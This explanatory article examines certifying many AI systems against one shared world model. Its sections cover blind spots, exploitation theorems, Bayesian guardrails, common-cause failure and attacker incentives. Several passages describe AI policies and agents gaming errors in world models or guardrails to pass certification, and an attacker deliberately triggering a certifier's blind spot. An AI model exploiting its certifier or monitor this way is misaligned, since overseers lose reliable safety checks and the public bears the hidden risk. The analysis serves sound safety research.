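# Certifying many AI systems against one world model: shared errors, gaming and attack

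## Certifying many AI systems with one world model

Regulators require aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to meet safety standards before use, and some AI researchers want a similar certification procedure for AI systems. In one version, a computer model of the world predicts what would happen if the system went into use. The system gains approval only if the predicted harm stays within a set limit.

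Most of the work in such a procedure goes into the world model, so it is natural to reuse the model for later systems and for systems from other developers. But an error in the model then affects many approvals at once. Developers and attackers may benefit from such an error, and a training process can find it without anyone intending it to.

### The three parts of a certifier

The usual name for this family of proposals is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components, which together produce a quantitative safety guarantee:

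- The **world model** predicts what will happen in an environment, including the effects of an AI system's actions.
- The **safety specification** states precisely which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability.
- The **verifier** is the procedure that checks whether a system meets the specification according to the world model.

The three together make up a **certifier**, which passes or fails each system. A **reference world model** is the one world model against which many AI systems are judged.

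The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. If a proof is not feasible, the verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the amount of computation grows. The framework does not restrict how the AI system is built or require that anyone can interpret its inner workings, so the same world model could be used to certify very different systems. The definition also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, so using a single model is optional.

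All of these guarantees hold only relative to the world model. A proof that a vehicle keeps its crash risk below one in a million applies to real roads only as far as the model is right about them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much model error can weaken a guarantee. Suppose that a specification covers *n* time steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a **policy**, the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, provably meets the specification in the model, it should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. Calculating this bound requires knowing ε. With ε at one in a thousand and *n* at 1,000, the bound is about 37 per cent. The actual probability may be higher, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the example shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken as the number of steps grows.

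### An invented example: ice on bridges

Bridges tend to freeze before the road on either side of them, because cold air passes below the deck as well as above it. Suppose that a reference world model for driving captures only part of this effect. It puts ice on 1 winter bridge crossing in 200, when the true figure is 1 in 20. The specification permits at most one serious crash per million winter crossings. A certifier built on this model approves 1,000 vehicles from many makers, and their designs fall into two groups. (For simplicity, crashes happen only on ice.)

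| Design | Crash risk on an icy bridge | Predicted crashes per million crossings | True crashes per million crossings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down before bridges | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Correct pass |
| Keeps its speed | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | False pass |

The verifier's arithmetic is correct in both rows. The error is in the model, which has a **blind spot**, a kind of situation in which it predicts too little harm. A **false pass** is the approval of a system whose true risk exceeds the permitted limit, here by a factor of five. The **fleet** is all deployed systems that the same certifier has approved, whoever built them.

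The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes a safeguard against this. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate them. If the driving model had assumed ice on every bridge whenever the air was near freezing, the designs that keep their speed would have failed certification, possibly along with some safe ones. However, modellers can only overstate hazards they have thought of.

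### Six levels of world model

The kind of world model affects how likely it is to have a blind spot and how easily an expert could find one. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale by how much safety each would provide if developers could make it work.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system |
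| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws |
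| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

In a Level 1 simulator, the error about bridges would be somewhere among the learned parameters, and only a test on the right kind of bridge would reveal it. In a Level 3 model, an auditor who knew about winter roads might notice that the model has no link between the air below the deck and the temperature of the surface. A Level 4 model would presumably get the heat flow right. But even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to establish safety, because safety also depends on starting conditions that physics alone cannot supply, such as whether a particular bridge is wet tonight.

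One certifier can mix levels, for example by using a stronger model for a vehicle's sensors and a weaker one for the people around it. Nobody can model human behaviour both accurately and transparently, so the framework suggests listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each.

A common objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They also argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This last point seems right, and it is an advantage over testing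 alone. The reply about uncertainty is weaker when one model is used to certify many systems. It helps where the model's stated uncertainty is large enough to cover its actual error, but in a blind spot the stated uncertainty is often small.

### Why developers and regulators might share a model

The most obvious reason to share one world model is to pay for an expensive full Level 3 expert audit once, rather than once per developer.

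A shared model also makes results comparable. If each maker used its own driving model, and one claimed 0.5 crashes per million crossings and another 0.8, those figures would be little help in judging which vehicle was safer, because the difference might come from the models. To set a single limit for society on how many accidents of a given size may occur per year, a regulator needs figures calculated on a common basis.

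Sharing also concentrates expert attention. A hundred specialists examining one model will probably find more of its faults than if they were spread over fifty. The Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, applies similar reasoning to its tools. Programme director Nora Ammann writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default to foster reuse, scrutiny and interoperability.

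These benefits come with a loss of independence. Safety engineers often rely on redundancy. If two components each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together only one time in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a vehicle that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar as a case where this calculation might apply. The calculation no longer holds when one cause can disable both components, and in the worst case they fail together one time in a thousand. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one shared cause **common-mode failure**. A related term, **monoculture**, means that many parties rely on the same model or algorithm. A monoculture may last for years without incident, but it makes common-mode failure possible. Researchers disagree about whether monoculture makes things worse overall.

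### Selection, optimisation and attack

An error in a reference world model causes harm only when systems that benefit from the error reach the road. This can happen in three ways.

*Selection* can happen without intent or search. Makers design vehicles for their own reasons, some designs happen not to slow down on bridges, and the certifier passes them. The number of false passes depends on how common such designs were to begin with. Commercial pressure may increase that number, since a vehicle that does not slow down arrives a little earlier and buyers may prefer it.

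*Optimisation* begins when a maker trains its driving policy inside the reference world model, or adjusts it repeatedly until it passes. Training rewards whatever lowers journey time without raising the predicted risk above the limit. The model understates the danger on bridges, so the policy may learn to speed up there. In **model exploitation**, a policy does well in a world model because of the model's errors, and does worse in reality. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that the error exists. There are proofs that imperfect models are exploitable in this way under some conditions.

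Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to stop measuring what people wanted it to measure once it becomes a target. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI systems in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and warn that a system can amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions when it uses computing power to plan. A small error in a certifier may grow in the same way. Selecting designs with the certifier would produce false passes at roughly the rate at which makers happen to build unsafe designs, but optimising designs to pass can push most of them towards the certifier's blind spot.

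*Attack* requires an outsider who finds the error and uses it on purpose. The attacker might study the certifier's verdicts, work out that it underestimates the danger of icy bridges, and then send false traffic reports that divert vehicles over bridges on the coldest night of the year. The vehicles need not be worse than those that selection alone would have let through, but the attacker can arrange for many of them to meet the hazard at the same time. Outsiders can also find weaknesses quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. That case concerned testing rather than a world model, but in both cases a limited team of evaluators would face a large number of users.

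### Scientist AI as a world model or a guardrail

A driving model is too narrow to certify general-purpose AI systems, which would require a world model that could predict the effects of almost any action. The most developed proposal for such a model is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues describe as non-agentic, meaning that it explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts carry an explicit measure of uncertainty. If the road records fitted equally well with a theory in which bridges freeze early and a theory in which they do not, the system should keep both theories and raise its estimate of the risk.

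Such a system could be used in certification in two ways. It could supply the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues would place at Level 2, or at Level 4 if it passed additional checks. It could also act as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. An ordinary certifier evaluates a policy once, before release, while a guardrail evaluates individual actions during use. Even so, a guardrail can repeat a shared error across many systems. If one guardrail with the bridge error monitored all 1,000 vehicles, it would approve the unsafe crossing each time a vehicle proposed it.

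The formal case for the design is more recent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior *P<sub>n</sub>*, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a starting prior and a fixed dataset. The guardrail withholds an output when the predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of giving no answer by more than a threshold. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

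P(dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

Here *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss before training begins, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the factor by which training can enlarge that share. The theorem establishes the bound, but the claim that both quantities are small rests on argument, not measurement. *R*<sub>shell</sub> should be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries, or by a very large amount. *C*<sub>bad</sub> should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

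The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, not shared blind spots. Bengio and colleagues state that safety holds relative to *P<sub>n</sub>*, not the true world, and that their theorems do not settle whether *P<sub>n</sub>* recognises the relevant hazards. If the dataset contains too few records of frozen bridges, *P<sub>n</sub>* may itself be too low, and a perfectly honest predictor will report the low figure on every query about icy bridges. The argument treats such coordinated underestimates as rare, but the bound does not count this one because it involves no deviation from *P<sub>n</sub>*. The paper does not cover honest mistakes from a lack of data, adversarial queries or the interaction of several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by the non-profit that develops Scientist AI, likewise describes the result as a formal case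 that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### The state of the programmes

No regulator or company appears to use a shared certifier of this kind today. The two best-known efforts in the area have moved in different directions.

ARIA's programme originally came close to this idea. According to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of an early funding call, the programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. In November 2025 the programme dropped its planned machine-learning phase. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and that many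 of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that £18 million once meant for machine learning now goes to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

The £59 million programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on these tools and on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects sharing £22 million will test whether AI can help to produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Many parties could use the resulting toolkit to build and check models, while each still wrote its own. Making proofs easier to produce does not remove their dependence on the model. Ammann notes that, as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding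 assumptions, which people must then audit with particular care. One planned tool is a monitor that checks during use whether incoming observations still agree with the model of the environment. Such a monitor might raise an alarm on an icy bridge even if the original certificate gave no warning.

LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is still pursuing something closer to a common safeguard. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports C$300 million from the two governments, partly for research staff and computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero aims to have its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will begin as a guardrail over other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A single guardrail over both would in effect be a shared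 certifier. LawZero (2026) had yet to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale in July 2026, when it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA.

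## Why a nearly correct world model can still pass an unsafe system

A small error in a world model can lead a certifier to pass an unsafe system, even when it certifies only one. The model may be accurate in almost every situation, but the system's policy helps determine which situations come up. If the policy often leads to the few situations that the model gets wrong, the model's accuracy elsewhere offers little protection.

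### Ranking the worse policy first

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation an exact definition. Its setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a reward at each step. The policy's value, *J*, is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A **transition model** gives the probability of each possible next state for a given current state and action. Reality has one transition model, and the world model is an approximation to it. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

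*J*<sub>real</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>real</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>model</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>model</sub>(π).

Here π is better in reality but π′ looks better in the world model, so a developer who used the model to choose between them would pick the worse one.

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which keeps the transition model fixed and examines what happens when the reward is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen. Some simplifications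 are therefore harmless, but it is not obvious in general which ones.

The harmless cases disappear once the robot's behaviour can vary smoothly. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any rich enough set of policies, two reward functions avoid reversals only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of all nearly optimal policies, so ruling out bad policies in advance does not help.

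Their proof depends on value being linear in the reward, so that doubling all rewards doubles every policy's value. The result for world models needed a different proof because value is not linear in the transition probabilities. A change at one step affects which states the policy reaches at all later steps.

### Why a small error is enough for a reversal

The new argument uses slopes, the rates at which a policy's value changes as the policy is adjusted. Suppose engineers can adjust a driving policy a little in many ways, for example by changing its speed on bridges or its distance from other cars. If any adjustment raises the policy's value in the world model but lowers its value in reality, engineers can produce two policies by taking a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction. The policy with the higher value in the world model then has the lower value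 in reality.

This is avoidable only if the directions of steepest improvement, the gradients, are the same in the model and in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that all policies then have the same ranking in the model as in reality. The proof relies on value being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions match in one small region, they match across the whole space of policies.

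The main theorem is that, on any rich set of policies, every pair of transition models is exploitable unless it is trivial (all policies have the same value under one of the models) or equivalent (both models give the same ranking of policies).

An invented example shows how little error this takes. A policy has two settings, *x* and *y*. In the model, raising either by one unit adds 1 to the value. In reality, a unit of *x* adds 1 and a unit of *y* adds 1.01. Raising *x* by 1.005 units and lowering *y* by one unit therefore increases the value by 0.005 in the model but decreases it by 0.005 in reality. This is a reversal of the kind the theorem requires, but it is tiny.

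The theorem does not establish that a reversal is large or that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about their own result, and add that their definition is arguably too strict. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan call the definition clearly too restrictive. They want one under which reward hacking occurs only when the true reward falls below a threshold. A threshold is also closer to what a certifier uses.

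A short list of policies is safer than a smooth range. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some imperfect reward function reverses no ranking, for instance because it treats two unequal policies as equal. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that their proof had left out, and shows that the guarantee does not carry over to world models. Its counterexample has three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of two states. The counterexample is mild because every possible transition model ranks these policies correctly. The guarantee fails only because no model can produce an imperfect ranking.

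If the policies in a finite list all have different true values, a sufficiently accurate model will rank them correctly, because its errors will be too small to change their order. The model's ranking is therefore more reliable when a certifier judges a few finished designs than when developers use the certifier during training, where the policy can change by tiny amounts in any direction.

### How far ahead a model is reliable

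*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* separates large reversals from small ones by defining a pair of models as ε-exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders under the two models and the gap between their values is larger than ε under each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so ε = 1 is the most a policy can earn in a single step.

The error of the model is δ, the largest total variation distance between the model and reality over all states and actions. For one state and action, this distance is the biggest disagreement about the probability of any set of next states. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and it is roughly the number of steps that count towards the value. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

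*H*(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest error per step (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 steps |

A model that is a hundred times more accurate is therefore reliable only about ten times further ahead.

The derivation is short. For an effective horizon *h*, an earlier result known as the simulation lemma limits the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality to

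*B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

A reversal involves two policies, so the two gaps in value add up to at most 2*B*. If both gaps are larger than ε, *B* must be too. The safe horizon is the value of *h* at which *B* equals ε. For example, *B* is exactly 1 when *h* = 11 and δ = 0.01.

The formula is also the best possible for a given δ, as a two-state example shows. In the good state a policy earns 1 per step, and in the bad state it earns nothing and can never leave. One action is safe, and the other has a 1 per cent chance per step of leading to the bad state. The world model swaps the effects of the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe policy is worth 11 and the risky one 10, but the model values the safe policy at 10 and the risky one at 11.

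Most errors do less damage than this. The paper compares pairs of models in a small environment with three states and an effective horizon of 10. A pair with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while a pair with a smaller error, δ = 0.64, had one of 4.35. The formula allows reversals of more than 8 for both. The damage an error does can therefore depend more on what the error is about than on its size.

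These results all assume a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that can observe the current state. A real vehicle's position and speed are continuous, and it has only a partial view of the road. The paper leaves both cases to future work.

### From rankings to passes and fails

A certifier compares predicted harm with a fixed limit, so a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct result. In the bridge example, the model ranks the two designs correctly, but its predictions for both are ten times too low, which puts the worse design under the limit. Ranking two policies in the wrong order doesn't matter for certification if both are actually well within the limit.

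The per-step error does give a bound on false passes, by a standard argument. Suppose again that the model's error is at most δ for every state and action. Run one policy in the model and in reality side by side, and match the random outcomes wherever possible. As long as the two runs have been identical so far, they remain identical for one more step with probability at least 1 − δ. They stay identical for all *T* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>*T*</sup>. Harm can occur in reality and not in the model only if the runs have separated, so

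true probability of harm ≤ predicted probability of harm + 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*T*</sup>.

With δ = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, the last part comes to 9.5 per cent. A policy can reach this worst case by staying in situations where the model predicts no danger but the true risk is 1 in 10,000 at each step.

A certifier could add this margin to every prediction before comparing it with the limit. This might work if the limit were 20 per cent. But if the limit is one serious accident per million trips of 1,000 steps each, δ must be no more than about one in a billion, even for a system predicted to cause no harm. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a traffic model is that accurate.

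Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar formula, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, but their ε is the probability that the model is wrong at a given step, while δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those nobody has observed. An estimate of ε from ordinary driving records would be an average over ordinary driving, so it might not hold for the policy being certified.

### Why a low average error is not enough

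The bridge example shows how misleading an average error can be. The model puts the chance of ice on a winter bridge at 0.005 instead of 0.05, so its error there is 0.045. Suppose the model is perfect everywhere else, and one step in 1,000 in the driving records is a bridge crossing. The average error is then 0.000045 per step, less than half the 0.0001 in the calculation above. The model would look excellent in a test on ordinary records.

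Over 1,000 steps, a policy that drives like the people in the records crosses about one bridge, so its true risk can exceed the predicted risk by at most about 4.5 percentage points. With the same world model, a policy that prefers routes along a river crosses a bridge at every tenth step. Its errors over 1,000 steps add up to 4.5, or 450 percentage points, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

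Training inside the world model will tend to produce the second kind of policy if routes over bridges save time. Picking the policy with the best predicted score out of many has the same effect on a smaller scale, since some policies score well only because the world model's errors favour them. Several experiments with learned world models have found this effect.

One remedy is to measure the model's error again on the situations the new policy encounters. This gives a much more relevant average, but someone has to run the policy in reality to collect the data, and certification was meant to judge the policy before that.

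### Overstating harm on purpose

The main reply from defenders of guaranteed safe AI is that a world model can err on the side of caution. They do not claim that it can be perfect. If the model overstates the risk of every policy, no unsafe system will pass. The model will still rank some policies wrongly, so it remains exploitable in the sense of the theorem, but the worst result is that a safe system fails.

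This is a good answer to the theorem, because a cautious model can be very inaccurate and still be useful. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, a model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, even if it leaves much undetermined. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit for tomorrow's temperature can be sound without predicting the temperature.

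The list of possible human behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can be sound in the same sense. But a long list may include a pedestrian stepping in front of the car at the last moment, and then no moving vehicle could pass certification. With a shorter list, someone has to decide which behaviours to leave out, and the certification won't cover any that they wrongly exclude.

### A cautious bound over many theories

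A certifier could keep many models and rely on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible, instead of building caution into a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a method can guarantee. It compares the method to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's.

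Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method does not have to consider all of them. It ranks the theories by their posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Write *K* for the set of theories that remain, *p*(τ\*) for the prior probability of the true theory τ\*, and η for the chance of failure that the user is willing to accept. If α is smaller than η × *p*(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − η,

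P(harm | τ\*) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) for any theory τ in *K*.

This holds for every action and at all times, even if the data are not independent. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the user accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, α must be below 1 in 20,000. The set *K* then includes some very unlikely theories, and any one of them can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a single reward is too high. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls, and a guardrail blocked any pull whose estimated risk was above a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very few pulls and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did roughly as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the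 theories.

A guardrail that used the true theory also allowed many explosions when the threshold was a 10 per cent risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. A limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter than the limit for the whole episode.

The method is most useful when two theories fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give the example of one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when an instrument records it. The data can't distinguish them as long as the instrument works, so if α is small enough, both will very probably stay in the set. A system that used the bound could then refuse to tamper with the instrument, because tampering counts as harm under one of the theories.

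The guarantee requires a countable set of theories that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. The proof also assumes exact posterior probabilities, which a real system would have to approximate with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem. They worry in part that the agent under the guardrail might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates. It would then be exploiting the guardrail in the same way that a policy exploits a world model.

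### A hazard that every theory leaves out

For blind spots, the most important condition is that the set contains the true theory. Suppose a certifier uses thousands of theories about winter roads, and none of them distinguishes bridges from other stretches of road. Ordinary stretches are icy 0.5 per cent of the time, bridges are icy 5 per cent of the time, and 1 record in 1,000 comes from a bridge. The theories that fit best will put the risk of ice at about 0.505 per cent everywhere, roughly a tenth of the true figure for bridges.

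More data of the same kind will not correct this. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in their predictions of the data as a whole. Those data come almost entirely from ordinary roads. As records accumulate, the remaining theories converge on a figure that is wrong for bridges. The most pessimistic theory's figure will be only slightly above the rest, so the certifier's stated uncertainty will be small.

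*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft note, argues that this makes the guarantee circular. Checking that the true theory is in the set requires checking that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound should solve. The objection is strong for an AI system that can act in any domain, but weaker for a narrow task such as controlling a furnace, where engineers may have good independent reasons to think their list of theories is complete.

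A very broad set of theories would be more likely to contain the true one, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact Bayesian inference usually takes too much computation. A broad set would also give the true theory a tiny prior. α would then have to be tiny too, and the guardrail might block nearly everything, as it did on the gambling machine.

Crude caution may work better here than many detailed theories. A rule that treats every surface as icy when the air is near freezing covers bridges, even if its author doesn't know that they freeze first. The author only needs to have thought of ice. The drawback is that vehicles must drive slowly on all roads in cold weather. The rule also doesn't help with other kinds of hazard, such as snow covering a camera.

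### Critics of guaranteed safe AI

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have each argued that cautious models of this kind will not be feasible for the problems that matter most. One of Dickson's examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it will never make a dangerous sequence. He argues that predicting how virulent a new virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the level of molecules.

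Defenders reply that a safe upper bound would be enough. A certifier could compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any combination might let the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would need far less computation than simulating a body. A sound bound can therefore be easier to obtain than a prediction. But the test can also miss a hazard, since a sequence that codes for a toxin could be dangerous without helping any virus enter a cell.

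Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He does not believe that a model of an open domain can be both sound and informative. Defenders partly agree. They accept that the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and that it suits chatbots poorly. They expect many narrow applications to add up to broad protection. They may be right about infrastructure, but this approach leaves general-purpose agents without a certifier.

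He also thinks that planning to monitor a system during use is pointless if one really has a guarantee. This seems too harsh, since a guarantee that depends on a world model is a reason to keep checking the model. A more serious problem with monitoring is that the first sign of a wrong model may come too late, when the vehicle is already on the ice.

Defenders also suggest two ways to shorten the period that a proof must cover. One is to pair the AI system with a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next few steps, the system will stay in situations from which the backup can recover. The other is to certify a system for a short period and then check it again. With δ = 0.0001, reducing the period from 1,000 steps to 10 lowers the margin for error from 9.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But a hundred such periods in a row bring the total back to 9.5 per cent,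 unless the checks in between lead to a better model. Both suggestions also depend on a model, either of what the backup can handle or of what will happen in the next few steps, though a model for ten steps is easier to test than one for a thousand.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that the approach has not yet produced a convincing demonstration. Defenders of the approach answer that the field is young and that funded projects are under way. The projects ARIA now supports concentrate on software and hardware, where designers control much of the environment and a complete model is easier to write than for a winter road.

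## How a shared error changes the risk across a fleet

When one certifier has approved a fleet of 1,000 systems, a blind spot in its world model can make many of them fail for the same reason, sometimes at the same time.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose that each of 1,000 approved systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, where failing means causing an accident that the certifier should have ruled out. The average is 10 failures a year, whether or not the failures are related.

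If 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the number of failures that year will usually be close to 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. A year with more than 20 failures would occur less than once in 500 years, and a year with none about once in 23,000.

Now suppose that the systems fail only because of one shared error, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of making all 1,000 fail. The average is still 10 failures a year, but the standard deviation is almost 100.

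Whether a shared error is worse than independent ones depends on how damage grows with the number of failures. If 1,000 failures did exactly 100 times as much damage as 10, the expected damage would be the same either way, but often they would do more. For example, a city might have enough spare traffic controllers to replace ten that fail, but probably not a thousand.

A shared error also makes a good safety record less informative. With independent failures, a year in which none of the 1,000 systems fails rules out any failure rate above about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With one fully shared error, the same year counts as a single trial and rules out only rates above 95 per cent. The fleet would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a failure, so a regulator could easily come to trust a certifier whose risk is far above the permitted limit.

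### When only some failures have a common cause

Most real fleets would fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often handle such cases with the **beta-factor model**, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

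λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The part (1 − β)λ covers failures that affect one component alone. The part βλ covers failures with a common cause, and the model assumes that each of these disables every component. β is therefore the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Applied to the fleet above, it gives roughly these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance per year that all 1,000 fail together | Average failures in other years | Standard deviation |
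|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | 10 | 3 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 9.5 | 22 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 31 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 5 | 70 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 0 | 99 |

A small β also undoes much of the benefit of redundancy. If two components each fail one time in a thousand, a β of 5 per cent raises the chance that both fail from one in a million to about one in 20,000. A third component of the same kind would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

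Nobody knows what β would be for a fleet of certified AI systems. Engineers estimate β from operating data, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. It gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the unit that makes decisions, and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, goes as high as 30 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) note in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that most models of this kind rely on operating data. No such data exist for a certifier that nobody has used yet.

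Assuming that a common cause disables everything is also too pessimistic for many blind spots. In the bridge example, the vehicles that slow down before bridges are safe enough despite the world model's error. Other models allow for partial effects, such as the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive at random and each component has some chance of surviving them.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 handbook, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, counts failures as having a common cause only if they overlap or occur within a short interval. Many crashes on icy bridges would not meet this test. If 500 vehicles keep their speed and each crosses 1,000 bridges in a winter, the expected number of crashes is 2.5 instead of the predicted 0.25, but those crashes would probably occur weeks apart. Even if every bridge froze on the same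 night and each vehicle crossed four of them, the expected number of crashes that night would be only 0.2.

The error about bridges therefore raises the accident rate for half the fleet without causing a mass failure. The systems would all fail together only if they met a hazard at the same time and very few of them could withstand it. AI systems that control electricity use on one grid might meet both conditions, since they would all respond to the same signal. An attacker might also create these conditions on purpose.

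### What an attacker can gain

The incentive to attack a certifier grows with the number of systems that share it. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a usable flaw in a certifier, and the flaw then yields $10,000 from each system the certifier has approved. The attack would break even at 100 systems and make a $9 million profit against a fleet of 1,000.

If 20 unrelated certifiers had each approved 50 of these systems, each flaw would bring an attacker only $500,000, and no attack would pay. With five certifiers, each flaw would bring in $2 million, and attacking all five would be profitable. On these figures, dividing the fleet equally discourages attack only if there are more than ten certifiers.

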